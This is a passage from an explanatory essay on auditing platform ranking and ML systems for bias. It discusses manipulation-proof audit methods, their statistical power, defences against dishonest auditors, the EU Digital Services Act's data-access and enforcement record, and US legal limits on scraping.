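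The auditor also has to measure her source's error rate without the platform's help. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform that can influence her estimate can always escape detection. In the example, it would only need to persuade her that her source is wrong 6.8% of the time. They compare this requirement to the rule that a company's financial auditors must be independent of it.

#### The simulated audits

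The experiment used census data to simulate a regulator's interface because no real one was accessible. The model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, with a disparate impact of 24%, and the simulated platform had to change 32% of its negative answers about women to pass the audit. The second source did not record gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. Of the 750 queries, 127 were comparisons with this source, which gave a statistical power of 70%.

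These figures don't transfer easily to other audits. If 32% of all compared answers had been false, the auditor would have expected about 43 mismatches instead of 7, and would almost never have missed the manipulation. The platform changed only some of its answers about women, which may explain part of the gap. The names came from a list of 20 that are popular in France, and guessing from real names would probably produce more errors. Power ranged from 37% to 80% depending on the kind of manipulation.

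Comparisons also use up queries that the auditor could have used to measure fairness. About 340 comparisons raised the power to 100%, enough to prove that the platform was lying. But the estimate of disparate impact then had a margin of error of 57 percentage points, too wide to show much about how unfair the platform was.

### Prior knowledge of the right answers

An auditor with no second source may still know some of the correct answers. For example, she can ask a moderation system about 1,000 posts that experts have already judged and count how often it disagrees with the experts. A platform that changes its answers to look fair will usually make more mistakes, and too many mistakes suggest manipulation. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) present this idea in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*.

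The auditor has to keep the collection of known answers secret, so a public dataset offers no protection. A platform that knows both the collection and how many mistakes the auditor will tolerate can look for answers that are fair and also accurate enough to pass. The paper proves that this search always succeeds if such answers exist, and they must exist for an honest and fair platform to have any chance of passing.

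Secrecy is not always enough, because even honest systems make mistakes and the auditor has to allow for them. Suppose she tolerates up to 150 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and the platform's real system makes 130. To look fair, the platform changes 40 answers. If 12 of the changes happen to correct mistakes and the other 28 create new ones, the total is 146 and the platform passes.

How well the method works also depends on the known answers. If they are very unequal between the groups, a platform has to give answers far from them to look fair, and the auditor will probably notice. If the known answers already satisfy the fairness test, the auditor has no chance of detecting the manipulation in the paper's model, because a platform that changes its own answers as little as possible to make them fair moves them closer to the known ones.

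In the first set of experiments, models used 2018 census data to predict whether people in Minnesota had a job, and the researchers compared results for white people and everyone else. In the second, models used photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as whether the person was smiling, and the researchers compared men and women. They measured unfairness as the difference in how often the two groups received positive answers. To simulate cheating, they applied four standard methods for making a model fairer, but only to the answers the auditor would see.

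The simulated platforms could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups, which was the entire original unfairness in almost all cases. The honest models disagreed with the known answers about 10% to 20% of the time, so the platforms could hide many extra mistakes among the ordinary ones.

The researchers then increased the audit from 100 questions to 5,000. In one of the four settings, predicting whether a celebrity was smiling, the amount of unfairness a platform could hide fell to zero. This task is easy, so good models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit on them. In the other three settings, a platform could still hide some unfairness. A larger audit measures the platform's mistake rate more precisely, but it does not make the task easier for an honest model.

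The limit is also debatable. In this experiment, the researchers set it at the error rate of the best model they could train. The theory assumes an honest platform never exceeds the limit, but a real one with a slightly worse model would exceed it and appear to be cheating. A higher limit would avoid this but leave more room for manipulation.

The main difficulty with ranking systems is that a feed rarely has right answers. No expert can say which post should come fifth for a particular user. The method suits narrower questions with definite answers, such as whether a chronological feed contains every recent post from the accounts a user follows, or whether a search for a hospital's exact name returns its website. A platform that steers users through the order of otherwise acceptable posts would pass all such checks.

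### Unannounced audits

The impossibility result assumes that the platform can recognise the audit. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, regulatory practice currently requires auditors to notify platforms in advance, which makes audits much easier to recognise.

The EPA changed its methods a week after it accused Volkswagen. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported that it would add road tests to its programme. In a letter to manufacturers, the EPA (2015) said that, in addition to the standard cycles, it might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably expect in normal use, to look for software like Volkswagen's. It did not say which conditions it would use, so manufacturers knew about the extra tests but couldn't design software around a fixed procedure.

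An auditor of a ranking system can likewise announce that she will run audits without revealing which accounts and dates she will use or what she will measure. Keeping the measure secret helps even if the platform recognises her accounts. A platform that knows she will compare the shares of political posts can equalise them, but making a feed look neutral by every measure she might choose is much harder.

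An auditor can run one announced and one unannounced audit, with matched accounts, and test whether the results differ. The test needs as many posts as any other comparison of two feeds. A difference would be strong evidence of special treatment if both audits ran at the same time. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the platform may have recognised both sets of accounts.

If the platform recognises only some of the unannounced accounts, accounts with identical instructions may split into two groups. The sum-of-squares test described earlier could detect the split if the gap between the groups is large compared with the usual differences between feeds.

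### Data donated by real users

Real users can let an auditor record what they see, for instance through a browser extension, as in several of the studies of X. Their accounts have long histories and show ordinary human behavior. A platform that singles out sock puppets would have no reason to treat these accounts differently unless it could identify which users were sharing data with the auditor.

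Donated feeds will differ from those of the auditor's own accounts even on an honest platform, so a difference between them does not prove that the platform treats auditors differently. Hannák and colleagues, for example, attributed most of the gap between real users' Google results and those of fresh accounts to personalisation. If Google had also treated fresh accounts specially, their comparison could not have separated the two causes. In the two-source test, a real user's feed is therefore a second source with a high and poorly known error rate.

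An auditor can lower the error rate by having a sock puppet follow the same accounts and watch the same videos as a donor, though she cannot recreate years of the donor's history. She can also ask donors to run a fixed set of searches while logged out, or compare things that should not depend on the user, such as whether a post still exists or how many likes it has.

Donors are volunteers, so they may differ from other users in age, politics or interest in technology. This matters a lot if the auditor wants to describe the average feed, but less if she is looking for special treatment, since she can compare each donor with an account built to match.

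In a case like Meta's, an auditor would not need to match anything. If donors had recorded the advertisements they saw in Japan before and during the clean-up, she could have calculated what fraction were scams from a sample that did not depend on the regulators' keywords. If 2% of the advertisements had been scams before the clean-up, she would have needed about 2,300 advertisements from each period to detect a fall to 1%, before allowing for correlation between advertisements shown to the same account. A drop to almost nothing, which the Ad Library searches suggested, would have taken fewer advertisements to confirm or rule out.

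## What wider access to platform data changes

An outside auditor usually collects too few observations to find a weak bias, and she can't be sure that the platform treats her like other users. Wider access can largely solve the first problem but often makes the second worse, because the company compiles the richest data and knows who will examine them.

### Four kinds of access

| Data | Who controls them | What someone could falsify |
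|---|---|---|
| Feeds donated by users | The users and the makers of the recording software | Donors can stage their behaviour, and a platform can leave items out of an official download |
| Results pooled by many auditors | Each auditor controls her own part | An auditor can invent her figures |
| Platform logs | The platform | The platform can omit, alter or select records |
| A permanent control group | The platform | The platform can choose who is in the group or change the baseline feed |

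Besides recording users' feeds with browser extensions, researchers can ask users to pass on the personal data that European law lets them download. Clément Henin, a specialist in explaining algorithms, prefers downloads because only audit enthusiasts will install an extension, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022). Downloads can also cover phone apps, which a browser extension can't record. But with downloads, researchers rely on the data the company provides instead of recording what appeared on the screen, as an extension does.

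Recruiting more donors doesn't remove the error from self-selection. Suppose political posts make up 15% of the average feed but 18% of donors' feeds, because people interested in politics are more willing to take part. If the shares vary between accounts as in the earlier examples, 10,000 donors would give an estimate that is 3 points too high, with a 95% interval of only about 0.16 points either way. Much of this error cancels if the auditor compares two feeds from each donor, but the result may still apply only to people like the donors.

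Pooling data across auditors mainly adds accounts. In the earlier example, detecting a 1-point shift took about 1,100 accounts per arm. An auditor with 110 per arm has about a 14% chance of detecting it, but ten such auditors who pool their data have the usual 80% chance. They must use the same labels and baseline, or their estimates will measure different things.

Logs can cover every exposure, so an auditor who has them can detect weaker steering than one with a small sample. They can also include information that no user sees, such as the posts the software evaluated but didn't show. With a record of those posts, the Abu Dhabi group could have tested much more directly whether TikTok's Republican skew came from ranking or from the supply of posts.

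Donated feeds can help check the platform's logs for missing records. If a platform deleted a random 1% of exposures from otherwise complete logs, 300 independent donated exposures would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing records. The check fails if the platform knows who the donors are and keeps their records intact.

A permanent control group stays on a baseline feed while everyone else gets the current ranking. Twitter once kept about 2 million users in such a group. If a platform with 50 million users randomly assigned 1% of them to a control group, researchers could compare the two groups' feeds and detect a shift of about 0.03 percentage points in the share of political posts. That is roughly 30 times smaller than the shift an audit with 1,000 accounts per arm could detect. Effects on people would still be harder to measure. Even if researchers could match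 every user to voting records, they would need about 2 million people in the control group to detect a 0.1-percentage-point change in turnout.

Keeping a group of users on a baseline feed lets researchers measure the effect of unannounced updates. But people who dislike the baseline feed may leave, which makes the remaining members less comparable with other users. Comparing the two feeds also misses any bias in moderation or account suggestions that affects both equally. A regulator could select the members at random to stop the company from choosing them, but would still have to check that the baseline feed stayed the same.

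### Relevance scores with privacy noise

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, propose an audit in which the auditor sees neither the platform's code nor its users' data. It has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses some content, such as a job advertisement, and a list of users whose gender or other relevant attribute she knows.
2. The platform calculates how relevant its model considers the content to each user.
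3. The platform adds random noise to protect the users and returns the distribution of noisy scores.
4. The auditor tests whether the scores differ between groups.

The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the released data would look almost the same with or without any one person's data.

Relevance scores help separate the model's contribution from other causes. If fewer women than men see a job advertisement, the cause may be that other advertisers are paying more to reach women, or that women use the platform differently. An outside auditor has to rule out such explanations one by one. Imana and colleagues point out that researchers first found evidence of biased advertising delivery in 2013, but no study attributed the bias to a platform's algorithm until 2019.

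They calculated how much the noise increases the sample needed to test one measure of fairness, equality of opportunity, which here means that equally qualified people from both groups should have the same chance of getting the advertisement. The noise multiplies the required sample by about 4 for typical settings and by at most 6.34. An audit that needs 10,000 users per group without noise would need about 40,000 with it. If the number of users is fixed, the smallest detectable bias roughly doubles. The increase is modest for a large platform, but it could rule out an audit of a minority with only 15,000 members.

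These factors apply to a comparison of two groups. The noise would probably hinder a search for a few heavily affected accounts more, because that search depends on individual extreme scores. The audit would also miss a rule that demotes posts after the model has scored them, because it measures relevance scores rather than exposure. The platform also knows that the questions come from an auditor. Like the dishonest lender, it could return false scores that look fair, and the noise would make them harder to spot.

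### Auditors who may be lying

When auditors pool their results, a company can also cheat by planting an auditor among them. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues present a defence against this, called AUDITOPUS, in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026). They tested it on language models that classify texts, not on feeds. They measure unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions, and a model passes if the estimated gap is at most 5 percentage points.

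The auditors might be hospitals or employers with sensitive records, so each shares only four counts: the number of queries and the number of positive decisions for each of the two groups. Adding up the counts matters because one auditor's records may be very unusual. In a test where 20 honest auditors held very different sets of queries, the middle 90% of their separate estimates spanned 181 percentage points.

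Without a defence, a few liars can control the result. In tests with 20 honest auditors, one liar made a model with a 6-point gap pass in every run, a model with a 15-point gap pass in 40% of runs and a model with a 27-point gap pass in 5% of runs. Two liars made all three models pass in every run.

The usual remedy is to discount outliers, but that also discounts honest auditors with unusual records. AUDITOPUS compares each auditor with her own past reports instead. The audit runs in rounds of 300 queries per auditor. After each round, the software checks whether an auditor's new counts fit her earlier ones in three respects: the share of queries about the first group, and the rate of positive decisions in each group. If the largest departure is S standard deviations, the new counts receive a weight of

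1 ÷ (1 + S)²

Honest auditors draw from the same records in every round, so their figures stay fairly stable. The simulated liars keep changing their figures to cancel out the honest results, so they lose most of their weight.

The table gives averages over the three models, which guessed people's occupations from their biographies, with between 1 and 19 liars.

| Method | Audits in which the unfair model passed | Average error in the estimated gap |
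|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 15.8 points |
| Median | 24% | 13.5 points |
| Average without the extremes | 41% | 9.0 points |
| AUDITOPUS | 3% | 3.4 points |

With AUDITOPUS, the models with 15-point and 27-point gaps never passed, even when 19 of the 39 auditors were lying. The model with a 6-point gap passed in 20% of those audits. A bias just above the limit is easiest to hide because the liars only have to move the estimate slightly.

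The experiments cover only liars who keep adapting. Biswas and colleagues argue that a consistent liar cannot react to the honest results, but a company that knows how unfair its model is may not need to. A liar who repeats the same invented counts in every round will have an S near zero and a weight near 1. Honest counts vary by chance, so a typical honest auditor has an S of about 1.3 and a weight of about 0.2. By a rough calculation, a consistent liar would count three or four times as much as an honest auditor, and two such liars among 20 honest auditors could make the model with the 27-point gap pass. The method also assumes that the company answers auditors' queries the same way it answers ordinary users' queries.

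### Why published code is not enough

In March 2023, Twitter published ranking code that showed how much each predicted action counts towards a post's score, but it did not release the model weights or training data behind the predictions.

Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 27, and the model predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. The post scores 0.37. If the model slightly overestimates replies to one party's posts and predicts 1.1%, the score rises to about 0.40. Many of that party's posts would move up a little, even though the published code hasn't changed. The error could come from the training data without anyone intending it.

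An auditor with the model weights could look for such errors, but she would still need production data, such as the available posts and each user's history, to find out what people saw. She would also have to confirm that the company uses the published version. She could do this by running the published code and weights on logged requests and comparing the output with the logged feeds, allowing for deliberate randomness. X changes its algorithm often, so she would have to repeat the test regularly.

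Published code is still useful for finding explicit rules and for suggesting hypotheses to test with data from users.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission had designated 28 such services by the end of August 2026 (National Law Review, *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox have until January 2027 to comply. The duties include assessing risks to elections and health, explaining algorithms to regulators and offering a feed that is not based on profiling (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). An auditor can compare that feed with the profiled one. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

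#### Independent audits

Article 37 requires these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors judge whether a company complies with its obligations, which is a different task from estimating a bias. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) gives verdicts as examples, such as FTI Consulting's finding that Pornhub does not comply with its duty to protect minors. The overview mentions no minimum detectable effect, and it is unclear whether any of the audit reports states one.

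Auditors also declined to judge many areas that regulators were already investigating. For example, KPMG did not assess how TikTok reduces risks to minors, and Deloitte excluded seven areas at Shein, including how users can understand and change its recommendations. The auditors explained that regulators had more detailed information than they did. This is understandable, but it leaves some of the areas of greatest concern without an independent verdict while an investigation lasts.

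In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewing documents and managers' statements cannot establish that a ranking system complies. They ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days, each pair consisting of a minor and an adult with the same interests, and classified 7,095 videos. They found no sign that TikTok matched formal advertisements to the minors' interests, which the law forbids. But other commercial videos, such as influencers' promotions, matched the minors' interests five to eight times as strongly as formal advertisements matched the adults'. Three pairs are too few to measure this precisely, but a check limited to the legal definition of an advertisement would not have covered these other videos.

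#### Access for researchers

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(12), in force since 2023, lets them ask the platform for data already public on its website or app. Article 40(4), which took full effect in October 2025, lets them request non-public data. A national regulator decides on these requests, and for most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers using either route have to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need to study risks to the EU, according to the European Commission (2025).

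The second route could provide logs, predictions and the results of companies' own experiments, but it has been very slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). The next day, a Commission official said that nobody had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, regulators still had not approved any request, according to Bruns's notes on a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

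One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the application in February 2026, after about 80 working days, and found fault with five of the seven points it assessed. Among other things, it found that the team had not shown that it was sufficiently independent or could keep the data secure (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, so less experienced applicants may well find it harder.

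Applicants also have to guess what data exist, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial, according to Bruns. During the consultation on the rules, researchers asked for data on the companies' A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a system. These data would be especially valuable for an audit because the tests already include control groups.

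#### Enforcement against X, TikTok and Meta

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision against a company under the DSA. The three breaches concerned misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising database and researchers' access to public data (Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). X had accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*.

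The decision matters for auditors beyond this case. The German outlet Netzpolitik reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission treats a wait of more than two months for public data as an undue delay. Netzpolitik also reports that eligible researchers may scrape public data without asking the platform first, and that a platform's terms of service cannot impose a general ban on scraping. These researchers can therefore collect their own data and compare it with what the platform supplies.

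Researchers can also go to court themselves. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group, unlimited access to public data until the end of June for a study of the Hungarian election.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to offer free access to public data, faster decisions and terms that allow eligible researchers to scrape. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an external audit (The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*). The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, adds that the published details leave X's new screening process unclear, so researchers will only find out whether it works by applying. The fine may also be overturned, and the US government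 has announced that it will join Elon Musk's challenge to it (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

The case against TikTok concerns the ranking itself. On 6 November 2026 the Commission told the company to change its For You feed because it believes the feed risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026)). Outside audits have disagreed about whether the feed leads users into rabbit holes of such content. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal found that TikTok sent a bot interested in sadness a flood of depressing videos within half an hour, but Finnish researchers who repeated the experiment found no rabbit hole, AlgorithmWatch reports. The Commission can demand internal data, so it is better placed to settle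 the question.

In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. Companies can respond to preliminary findings or offer commitments before a final decision. The Commission is now evaluating the whole DSA and aims to finish by November 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026)).

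### Breaking the terms of service in the United States

American researchers have no equivalent right to data. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, introduced in December 2022, would have required large platforms to share data with approved researchers, but that Congress did not pass it.

Researchers who use fake accounts or scrape pages against a platform's terms now face less risk of prosecution than Sandvig and colleagues feared in 2014. Sandvig and other researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court, and in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) a federal court in Washington, D.C., held that violating a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court then read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), though it left open whether breaching contractual limits on access can ever violate it.

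Auditors who scrape platforms face a greater risk from civil claims than from criminal prosecution. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, an appeals court held in 2022 that scraping public pages probably does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a lower court later found that hiQ, a data company, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. A platform can also close researchers' accounts, as Facebook did to a New York University team studying its political advertisements. An auditor who commits no crime may therefore still lose access to data halfway through a study.

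### The platforms' objections

Platforms object to wider access, citing privacy, security and trade secrets. The privacy concern is real, because a record of what someone watched can reveal their health, politics or sexuality. Facebook has cited EU data protection law as a reason for limiting what it shares. Many audits, however, need only counts or scores with added noise.

Bruns notes that companies that call their data too sensitive for researchers also sell data to paying customers. This is a good reply to those companies when the data is public. According to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), the access X offered researchers was equivalent to a package anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. The reply is weaker for detailed logs of what individuals saw, which that package does not include.

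Platforms also argue that researchers might handle the data carelessly. The law therefore requires applicants to prove in advance that they can keep data secure, and the refusal of the TikTok request suggests that regulators take this requirement seriously. The Irish regulator can also end access if researchers stop meeting the conditions, as a law firm explains on Mondaq.

Article 40(5) lets a platform ask for changes to a request if disclosure would seriously endanger confidential information such as trade secrets, but the platform has to propose an alternative. Imana and colleagues' design would protect the code and model weights because only scores leave the company. Confidential access also keeps the details from spammers who would use them to manipulate the ranking, but it means outsiders cannot readily check the results. A second team would have to apply separately and might wait months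 for an answer, and the platform may have changed its algorithm many times by then.
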